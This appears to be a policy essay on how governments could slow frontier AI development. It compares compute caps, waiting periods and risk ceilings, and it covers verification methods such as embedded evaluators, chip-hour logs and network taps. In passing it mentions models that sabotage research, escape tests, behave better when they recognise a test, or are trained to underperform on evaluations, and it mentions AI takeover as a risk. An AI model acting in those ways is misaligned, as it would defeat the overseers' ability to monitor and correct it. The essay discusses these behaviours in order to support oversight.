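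Open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, raise a similar conflict. Simon Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter supporting them in the summer of 2026. Three days later, the company said it had "never advocated for a ban" on such models, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A crackdown would make models harder to steal, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, and no rule can easily separate the two effects.

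Exempting small developers deals with much of the paperwork problem, but it doesn't help a challenger that grows large enough to threaten the leaders, because the exemption ends at that point. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature on the July statement "a bit conflicted" because he opposes regulatory capture and is wary of what governments might do with such powerful technology.

### Could officials punish companies they dislike?

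The US government restricted particular models in 2026, so officials could plausibly hold back one company's work. A regulator with wide discretion could delay a company's model because its chief executive had criticised the president, or approve a friend's model despite faults that would block another company's.

The AI Futures Project thinks a compute limit is safer in this respect. If every frontier developer is allowed to use the same share of its chips for research, auditors can check that share, and a company that complies can show it. A corrupt official might still ignore a favoured company's violations, but investigators could compare the company's records with the limit.

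The official has much more discretion when a rule depends on judgments of risk. One assessor might put a company's risk for the coming month at 0.8% and another at 3%, and nobody could prove that either was biased. The group considers a limit on risk the best kind of rule if a government runs it well, but admits that such a limit is more vulnerable to "government malice" and to incompetence. The group also expects companies to press assessors for lower estimates.

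Its main protection is to use several outside assessors and take a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. An official then couldn't give the harshest assessor more influence over a company the government disliked. But a single assessor can still shift the average. Suppose the limit is 1% a month, four assessors estimate 0.8%, and a fifth, under political pressure, says 3%. With equal weights the average is 1.24%, and the company has to stop. The median, or middle estimate, would still be 0.8%. But using the median would also mean ignoring a lone assessor who had found something the others missed.

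Even a compute limit can favor some companies over others, because somebody chooses the formula. An official could pick the 70% customer requirement to hurt a start-up, or a fixed number of chips to hurt the largest company. But the company could see the formula and object to it in public before it took effect. This advantage over a private judgment is a good reason to prefer the cruder rule wherever people don't trust the government to be fair.

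### Political backlash

A slowdown can go wrong politically even if nobody abuses it. If governments stop AI development and no danger appears, people may decide that the warnings were false, because they couldn't easily tell whether the pause had prevented a disaster or was never needed.

Grace thinks people give this too much weight. In her view, much of the public dislikes AI but feels powerless to affect it, and would become more active after seeing that governments could control it. She also thinks a first pause would make a second one easier because the means of imposing one would already exist.

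Her readers argued over whether Covid-19 supports her argument. One pointed out that governments have more experience of pandemic measures than they had in 2020, but that the measures are now more politically toxic. Another replied that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, while a pause in AI research would hardly affect most people. I find the second point persuasive about daily life but less so about money. Roughly 40% of the stock market depends on hopes for AI, so a sudden stop could reduce the pensions even of people who don't use it.

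Another reader thought an early pause was about equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later one. It could backfire if China caught up during the pause, or if powerful interests could fairly say that it had done little to reduce the risk. Nobody has good evidence on this. A modest limit that companies can accept seems less likely to provoke a backlash than a dramatic halt. Governments could also say at the start what they hope to learn from the limit, so that voters can judge it by more than whether a disaster happened.

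### Limiting the power to slow AI

Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring openness and adding expiry dates so that no institution becomes entrenched. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, another signatory, hopes that any tools governments develop won't be "expansive or excessive".

A narrow law would cover only the largest developers' research into more capable models. Ordinary software, small companies and the use of existing models would be exempt, so inspectors would have less reason to pry and officials would have fewer people to threaten. But Belrose expects developers to exploit any narrow definition, for example by building more efficient models just below a size limit. As algorithms improve, the law would have to cover more to keep working. Requiring legislators to vote on each expansion would be slower than letting the regulator decide, but it would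 stop the regulator from extending its own powers.

Courts could also protect companies from unfair orders. American judges can already overturn an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or the agency ignored the law. They could fairly easily decide whether a company had broken a compute limit, but they would probably defer to the experts on whether its monthly risk was 0.8% or 1.2%. Judicial review therefore works best alongside a uniform rule.

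Court review of an order to stop AI training also has to be quick. If the order didn't take effect until a court had ruled, a company could finish a dangerous training run first. If it took effect at once and the case lasted two years, an innocent company might be ruined before it won. One compromise is an order that starts immediately but lapses after a few weeks unless a judge upholds it.

Most of these protections take time to build. Governments have to find competent assessors, and judges need a way to examine secret evidence. A complete pause needs much less, and the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose a slowdown on American companies with almost no preparation. Officials would also find it hard to use a pause against a single developer, because it would apply to every frontier developer. Its main weakness is that it might not end, but legislators can write an expiry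 date into even a hurried law.

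## Which rules could slow AI, and how does each one fail?

A government that decided to slow AI could limit the size of training runs, the chips used for research, the models researchers may use, or the danger a company creates. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that unless people work out these mechanisms now, policymakers will choose a flawed one later. All the available rules have flaws. Some would let companies carry on much as before, and others would stop the wrong work.

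### Limits on the size of a training run

Existing rules mostly identify powerful models by the number of calculations used to train them, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Beyond Training* (2026) compares these rules and finds that all of them use a training threshold and none imposes obligations on inference (running a trained model). A government could use such a threshold to try to slow AI development by banning training runs above, say, 10²⁶ FLOP.

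Better training methods would weaken the compute limit every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that training efficiency improves between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At 3-fold, a developer who stayed within the limit could, after two years, build a model that would take 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. At 60-fold, that model would take 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters.

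Developers can also get around the limit without waiting for better methods. *Beyond Training* lists four ways: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an already trained model, and giving a model more compute when it answers. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Even a perfectly enforced limit on large training runs would leave most research unrestricted. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* estimates that final training runs use about a tenth of research compute, though it relies on one company's figures for one year. Researchers use much of the rest for experiments, where they find better methods that weaken the limit. These experiments also need chips, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier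 AI Models* (2025) suggests that restricting compute may also slow the discovery of new methods.

Newer proposals therefore tend to limit total research compute. A limit on single runs is still a useful backstop, because one enormous training run is harder to disguise as customer work than a thousand small experiments.

### A pause with every chip serving customers

The AI Futures Project lists four options for slowing American developers. The simplest is to require them to use 100% of their compute to run inference for outside customers. Any chips that customers don't want stand idle. Auditors don't have to decide which research is acceptable, because no research is allowed on the chips. The companies keep their revenue, and a government could impose the rule almost immediately.

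Such a pause would stop safety research that needs chips, along with everything else. The economist Li Gan has a model that shows why this matters. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a model in use from the danger of moving to a stronger one. In simplified form, the danger in any month is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the danger from using the current model, *k* is the danger from each step forward, *v* is the speed of progress and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause brings *v* down to zero, but *h* remains for as long as the model is in use. The danger then falls only if *S* grows, and safety researchers without chips can't add to it very quickly. They could still learn something by watching how customers' models behave.

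The AI Futures Project would like a pause to allow safety research, but auditors would then have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. The project treats the all-customer version of the pause as a stopgap until a government is ready to let training resume.

Companies can stockpile data before a pause, and a six-month pause that ends before AI becomes dangerous doesn't lengthen the dangerous period. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* still makes a case for a pause if dangerous abilities would appear suddenly, without warning signs that could guide a gradual slowdown.

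A hurried international pause would be more disruptive than a domestic one. The United States can send auditors into American companies, but neither it nor China could quickly confirm what the other's chips were doing. The AI Futures Project thinks each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

A government could instead allow some capabilities research by requiring companies to use minimum shares of their compute for other purposes. In the AI Futures Project's example, companies use at least 70% for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities research.

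A 70% minimum would at least roughly double customers' share of Anthropic's compute spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic documents showing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% to 38% of that spending. Safety work took about 6% of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. Customers might want the extra compute, since Anthropic says demand has historically exceeded its capacity, but the company also warns that its hardware could prove poorly suited to its needs. If customers didn't buy enough, companies would have to cut prices or leave chips idle.

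The harder problem is making sure the 25% really goes to safety. Most research is likely to mix safety and capability work. For example, a technique for finding out why a model makes mistakes can make the model both safer and more capable. The company also knows far more about its research than the regulator does.

The AI Futures Project avoids this judgment by requiring publication. If a company uses its safety chips to find a better training method, it pays for all the research and then has to give the method to its competitors. It would do better to work on the method with the 5% that it can keep secret. Auditors mainly have to check that the company published its work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for.

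The group would begin with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. They would publish all their results and nearly all their code, except things like code that reveals a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more, but the auditors would see the full records and make sure any progress on capabilities was published. If this worked, the government could raise the minimum to 25%.

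A company won't want to use its best code and methods in safety experiments that it must publish, so researchers may end up studying systems unlike the ones that worry them. Chinese companies can also read whatever American companies publish. More exceptions to the publication requirement would reduce both problems, but somebody would have to decide which projects deserved them, and the requirement was meant to avoid that judgment.

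Requiring companies to spend a minimum amount of compute on safety research could help even if it didn't slow AI. Gan models a company that spends 50% of its compute on capabilities research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers, and faces a 75% chance of catastrophe during takeoff. If the company spends less compute on customers and more on safety, especially early on, the chance falls to 51% without any delay. Customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during takeoff. If the risk starts at 25%, the same policy reduces it to 14%.

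These results depend on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be, and the model has strongly diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and raising it from 5% to 25% speeds it up by about 62%. A big increase in chips would therefore produce a much smaller increase in safety knowledge.

### A cap on capabilities research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, limit capabilities research directly and let companies decide how to use the rest of their compute. Their example, with rounded figures, looks like this:

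| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

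The cap gains only about a year partly because it limits the share of compute used for research, while total compute keeps growing. A company that cuts its research share from 64% to 15% loses about three-quarters of its research chips. If its total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world, it regains that number in about 18 months. Anthropic's spending on compute recently doubled about every six months. At that rate, the recovery would take about 13 months, though the company would still have far fewer research chips than it would have had without the cap.

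Gan works through a similar case, assuming that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of research compute. If a company halves the share of its compute that goes to research, it works at about 71% of its former speed. Without growth in compute, takeoff would last 18 × √2 months, a delay of 7.5 months. With growth, the delay is only 4.1 months, because the company has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. The same formula gives a delay of about nine months if the research share falls from 64% to 15%. This is roughly in line with Larsen and Dean's figure of a year, although they start counting at a different point.

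A limit on research compute would slow AI more. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests allowing 10% of what companies spent on compute at the end of 2026. If total compute then quadrupled, the limit would equal 2.5% of the new total. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. A fixed limit would still allow some progress through better methods, and regulators would have to decide when to raise it.

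A cap also needs a definition of capabilities research. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This stops companies from relabelling ordinary research as safety work. But some of the most useful safety work also makes models more capable, so it would compete with other capabilities research for the 15% allowed under the cap. A company that wanted to stay competitive might cut this safety work first.

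Companies might do research on compute that the rule doesn't count, or put capabilities work in the wrong category. Larsen and Dean worry about both because neither requires anyone to lie. A company could also split into several smaller ones unless the rule counted them together. And if the cap applied only to the largest developers, smaller ones could catch up.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes adding a tax on research compute that rises as a company approaches the cap. A cap makes the amount of research predictable but leaves the cost to the company uncertain. A tax sets the price, but the government has to guess how much research companies will still do. A company that expects a better model to earn billions may pay the tax, so it would slow AI less as AI became more valuable.

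### A waiting period before new models do research

Under the AI Futures Project's rule, a new model must wait nine months before it may do AI research. This limits researchers' tools but not their chips. How much it slows research depends on how much AI is speeding research up. If the newest model makes research 10% faster than a nine-month-old one does, the rule slows research by only about 9%. If the newest model makes it three times as fast, the rule slows research by two-thirds. The rule therefore slows research most when AI is rapidly improving itself. People who doubt this will happen have less reason to object, because in their view the rule will change little. The wait also gives people nine months to find out whether a model is inclined to sabotage research before it is allowed to do any.

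A waiting period is now part of the law that Amodei wants. In his November essay, Amodei sets out five principles for legislation:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
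3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Amodei favours blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

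He also wants the federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

Six 60-day waits, one for each generation of models, would cause a total delay of less than 360 days, because researchers keep working during each wait with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates a delay of 84 days for the 14-day version, on the generous assumption that nothing else happens during each wait.

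Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days. Lifland gets a similar result with the same model, estimating that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

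Amodei hopes that pacing will gain an extra year or two, so his initial waiting period would give much less time than he thinks the world needs. The agency could lengthen it, but would have to do so before AI research became fully automated. Häggström, who wants developers to stop altogether, considers even a longer wait far too weak.

A company could evade the words "significantly more capable" by making many small improvements and arguing that none was significant. Auditors would also have to decide when a model is helping with AI research. An engineer might ask it to fix ordinary software that the company later uses in training. Without exceptions for safety testing and monitoring, safety researchers would have to study new models with older, weaker assistants. But each exception would give companies another category in which to hide research.

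California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, shows how an old kind of threshold can undermine the newer rules. From April 2027, the bill would cap research compute and impose a waiting period, though it doesn't yet say how strict either would be. It exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's sponsors, support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) but want to remove or revise this exemption. They think a new model below the threshold is probably already better than the older, larger models that companies could use under a waiting period of several months. A company could therefore use the smaller model for its research and hardly slow down.

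Lifland and colleagues found other gaps too. A start-up could use a frontier developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and the developer might then get the results. Each company could choose how to measure compute, so it could pick the method that made its research look smallest.

A cap and a waiting period work well together. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find that a cap slows progress immediately, while a waiting period does more in the long run. They would use both if politics allowed. They consider the two about equally good, so if they could have only one, they would choose whichever was feasible.

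### A ceiling on assessed risk

The remaining option, from the AI Futures Project, is to limit the existential risk that assessors attribute to each company, for example to 1% a month. A company near the limit could slow down, withdraw a model that had misbehaved, or switch to a safer but less efficient design, choices that none of the cruder rules rewards.

A limit of 1% sounds strict until the months add up. Suppose three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 18 months. That makes 54 chances for something to go wrong, each with a 99% chance of passing safely. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

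1 − 0.99^54 ≈ 42%

This is close to the AI Futures Project's illustrative 40%. If the project's 75% risk without the rule were spread over the same 54 company-months, each company's risk would be about 2.5% a month.

This calculation assumes takeoff lasts 18 months, as it would at full speed, but the rule is supposed to slow takeoff down. If takeoff lasted 30 months and each company stayed at the limit throughout, the total risk would be about 60%. To keep it near 40%, the government would have to lower the limit to about 0.57% a month. A monthly limit therefore doesn't cap the total risk. A company that stays at 1% a month for years can be more dangerous than one that gets through takeoff quickly at 2%.

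The calculation also treats the three companies' risks as independent. If they all used similar methods and would fail in the same month, the total risk over 18 months would be only about 17%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between.

Gan shows how a risk ceiling can conflict with a limited lead over China. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times to meet the ceiling. Using all the company's compute, they would need about 2.9 months for each halving, or at least 17 months in total. If the company can delay by one year, it has 30 months in total.

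That looks feasible, but if safety research were only 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the safety work alone would take the full 30 months. The company would then have to break the ceiling or lose its lead. The productivity of safety research is unknown, so a ceiling leaves the length of the delay uncertain. Under a cap on research, the government knows roughly how long the delay will last but, for the same reason, can't tell how much safer it will make anyone.

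### Can anyone estimate a monthly risk?

The existing figures are mostly illustrations. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same three-company example and states that its numbers describe a scenario and don't estimate the risk of a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project notes that a METR report on frontier risks, based on access to several companies, contains no numerical risk estimates.

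Experience would be slow to correct bad risk estimates. A company with a true risk of 1% a month, the most the rule allows, has an 83% chance of getting through 18 months without a catastrophe. At 3% a month, three times the limit, the chance is 58%. Assessors would therefore learn very little from 18 months without a catastrophe about which number was right. They could count smaller incidents, such as models escaping from tests, but they would have to guess how many of those would have led to something irreversible.

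Westover thinks nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would therefore have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects that companies would probably carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". That could be worse than no rule, because people might relax once an official assessment existed.

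An accurate assessment could still come too late. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as the driver expected. A company could also create danger without deploying anything, if somebody stole its methods and used them less carefully. A company has less reason to run difficult tests if a bad result can stop its work. Assessors could also halt a safe project for so long that a rival overtook it.

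Rough risk estimates are still good enough to stop an obviously reckless project. Assessors may be able to tell a company with almost no safeguards from one with many, even if they can't tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk. Lifland accepts that decisions to block a model will be contested, but would still give the government that power because the alternative is to let companies judge themselves. But risk estimates are a poor way to set the everyday speed of an industry, at least until assessors have a record that others can examine.

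That is a reason to start with rules that depend less on judgment. Westover would begin with a six-month waiting period, strict limits on research compute, or both, and develop better risk assessment in the meantime. The AI Futures Project would start with a pause, unless dangerous capabilities still seem far enough away to skip it. The choice depends mostly on how much time is left. If AI is about to automate its own research, a government may have to use whatever rules it can impose within weeks.

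| Rule | Speed of introduction | Ease of evasion | Effect when risk is highest | Harm if badly run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training runs | Fast, because existing laws already use training thresholds | Easy, and easier every year | Weak, because most research continues | People feel safer than they are |
| All compute for customers | Fastest | Hard during the pause, but companies can prepare for its end | Strong if it is still in force | Safety research stalls and progress jumps afterwards |
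| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Slower, because it needs auditors and publication rules | Moderate | Moderate, and weaker as compute grows | Chips stand idle and rivals learn from published work |
| Cap on capabilities research | Slower, because it needs records of how companies use compute | Moderate, through relabelling and outside compute | Moderate, and weaker as compute grows | Companies cut useful safety work and smaller developers catch up |
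| Waiting period for new models | Slower, because auditors must recognise AI research | Moderate, but easy if small models are exempt | Strong at nine months, modest at 60 days | Safety researchers lose the best assistants |
| Ceiling on assessed risk | Slowest, because it needs competent assessors | Easy if companies can talk assessors into low estimates | Potentially strongest, if the estimates are good | Dangerous work gets official approval, or safe work stops |

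## How could anyone check that a slowdown is being kept?

A cap on research or a waiting period works only if somebody notices when a company breaks it. Otherwise, it mostly restrains the companies that comply. Suppose two equally capable companies agree to cut capabilities research from 64% of their compute to 15%, and only one does. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the company that complies slows to about 48% of its old speed, and the one that cheats moves about twice as fast as its competitor.

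A company that cheats also has to hide what it is doing. It can't report an accident with a model it wasn't supposed to build, or ask outsiders to test that model, as it might have done in an open race. The less scrupulous company would be ahead, and the public would know less about it than if nobody had promised to slow down. Similarly, the Soviet Union kept making biological weapons in secret after signing a treaty that had no inspections.

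Checking a company is much easier than checking a rival state, because a government can demand a company's records and prosecute executives who lie. A state that wants to cheat can forge records, tamper with chips before they reach a data centre and order its staff to keep quiet. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough for American rules. It expects an agreement with China to need more robust verification equipment.

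### Outsiders inside the companies

Amodei calls embedding evaluators in AI companies the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. The evaluators would also report incidents and examine both how a company trains its models and the finished products.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face hack, because those problems arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research is itself an evaluator and benefits if companies agree, but its point about timing is especially strong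 for pacing, because the models that speed up research are often ones that nobody outside the company has seen. A waiting period can't be enforced without knowing which model wrote yesterday's research code, and somebody with an employee's access can look that up.

Companies have made some progress since September. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on the day Amodei made it. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

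Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

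OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models could covertly work against OpenAI. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

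METR's first assessment at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. That could reveal a lot about how the model behaves, but it won't show whether OpenAI is keeping to a limit on all its research.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to decline the audit. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, but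 friendships would still be allowed.

More evaluators from different backgrounds would help with the first two problems, but only a law can fix the third. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could withdraw it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors for finding something embarrassing. Amodei's November proposal would make embedded evaluators compulsory, but someone would still have to act on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give them little weight in decisions about development.

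### Adding up the chip-hours

Six people can't watch everything that thousands of employees and a much larger number of AI agents do. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, with the type of work, the user, the kind of chip and the hours used. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company would then publish the share of compute that went to each use, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

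Larsen and Dean think nearly every kind of pacing would benefit from these disclosures, including rules about safeguards. Without them, a company could apply a required safeguard on most of its chips, ignore it on the rest and misreport what those chips were doing.

The method is useful because the total number of chip-hours is fixed. A company with a million chips has 24 million chip-hours a day, and all of them must appear in the log. If customer work, research and idle time add up to only 97%, the auditor knows that the log is missing 3% of the chip-hours, the equivalent of 30,000 chips.

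A company that wanted to cheat would report forbidden research as something permitted, such as idle time. In Larsen and Dean's example, 7% of the company's compute is idle. If a company with a 15% cap on research compute secretly used all those idle chips for research, it would have nearly 50% more research compute and, under the square-root rule, would work about 21% faster. An electricity meter could catch this, since busy chips draw much more power than idle ones. Research disguised as customer work would be harder to detect.

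Auditors can check a random sample of the log instead of reading all of it. If a company has mislabelled 1% of its chip-hours, an auditor who examines 300 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one mislabelled hour. But the auditor still has to recognise that hour as research, and can't sample chips that never entered the log, such as those that another company uses on the audited company's behalf. Invoices and contracts might expose such an arrangement.

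### Testing models and hearing from staff

An auditor could also measure what the models can do instead of monitoring chips. The AI Futures Project suggests testing unreleased models regularly, partly with private tests that companies can't prepare for. If a company says it has slowed down but its best internal model keeps improving at the old rate, either the rule is flawed or the company's records are wrong.

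A good score is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a bad score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because a company could train the model to underperform. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the model extra training on the relevant tasks, which tends to bring out a hidden ability, and by having AI systems search the company's records for attempts to train it to underperform. The tests also depend on the company handing over its best model. An evaluator with access to the company's systems can check that, which is a reason to combine testing with access.

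Employees may know about a violation that no outsider would think to look for. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce a domestic limit if the penalties for cheating were harsh. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

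Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 3% chance of reporting it within a year, whatever the others do. If 50 people know, the chance that somebody reports it is 78%. If only ten know, it is 26%, and whistleblower protection that doubled each person's chance would raise it to 46%. The problem grows as companies hand their research to AI agents, because fewer people then need to know about a violation, so whistleblowing may work worst when a slowdown matters most.

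### When the other side is a government

An agreement between the United States and China could begin with a list of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that inspectors could immediately visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Newer chips might report their location by measuring how long signals take to reach known servers, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the location. A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI also lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things people can check now or soon.

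Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. The easiest way to find out would be to look at the code and data, which neither country wants to show the other. Most of the technical work is about learning enough to check the slowdown without seeing them.

**Limiting the connections.** Chips that train a large model together have to keep exchanging large updates. At one byte per parameter, each update for a trillion-parameter model is a terabyte. A link that carries 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours to send one, but it could easily carry written answers to customers. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access, and inspectors wouldn't have to see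 any code.

Developers could respond by compressing the updates. Compressing them a hundredfold would cut the 28 hours to 17 minutes. Hardware limited to inference could also help a forbidden project by producing large amounts of training data for a hidden cluster.

**Recording the traffic.** Inspectors could attach devices called network taps to a data centre's cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes taps that store a short fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves, without passing the contents to the inspectors. A tap at the edge of a data centre makes the results of secret work harder to get out, though it doesn't directly prevent the work itself.

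*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how inspectors could use such records. They would choose some at random and rerun the declared jobs on a separate computer with no outside connection. If a new result didn't match the fingerprint, inspectors would know the operator had lied about the job. If they rechecked one answer in a million, a state that faked three million answers would have about a 95% chance of getting caught. The second computer is a problem, though, because the inspectors have to trust its results and the operator has to trust that it doesn't leak secrets.

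Inspectors could look for undeclared training by measuring electricity use, because training and inference draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports that a sensor on a single Nvidia chip detected training hidden among customer work, but the method can fail without warning if someone has corrupted its baseline recording. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) studies whole data centres but uses simulated data for lack of real measurements. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter alone can't confirm that the declared work took place. Inspectors would therefore need to combine it with another check, such as rerunning jobs.

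**Proving what a program did.** Some chips have a sealed-off area that can certify which program is running without revealing it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that this still needs research before governments could rely on it for AI chips. A zero-knowledge proof instead uses mathematics to show that a statement about a computation is true while keeping the data secret. Producing one takes far more computing than the original work. But if a proof took a million times as much computing as the answer it covered, a data centre that used 0.1% of its compute for proofs could cover one answer in a billion, chosen at random.

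| Check | What it can show | Readiness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Declared chips haven't moved | Available now | Foreign inspectors need access |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The chips can't easily train a large model together | Close, with minor changes to existing technology | Rewiring, and limits on services that need more data |
| Network taps and repeated jobs | The declared work matches the traffic | Prototypes | Separate computers that both sides accept |
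| Tamper-resistant processors added to chips | A chip is doing the declared work | Under two years to design and test one version, on a 2024 estimate, before installation | Fitting them to a very large number of chips |
| Power sensors | Training may be taking place | Small tests and simulations | Sensors, and trusted computers to analyse the results |
| Certificates from the chip itself | Which program ran | Needs research | Replacing chips that aren't secure enough |
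| Zero-knowledge proofs | A claim about the work is true | Immature | Very heavy computing |

The lead times may be optimistic. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification is possible, and the firm is building some of the equipment. But according to the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source prototype of a network tap, Amodo Design graded the 17 engineering tasks behind Plan A's checks and found that most were not started or not on track.

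Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend using several methods that would fail for different reasons. If three checks each had a 50% chance of missing a violation and failed independently, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. Two devices from the same compromised supplier wouldn't give that protection, because both could fail for the same reason.

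### Chips that nobody has declared

These methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. A state could declare most of its data centres, let inspectors into them and train a forbidden model in an undeclared one.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and one secret project is unlikely to have them all. But a million chips is about 5% of the total, as many as the whole world would be using for capabilities research if every country followed a 5% limit.

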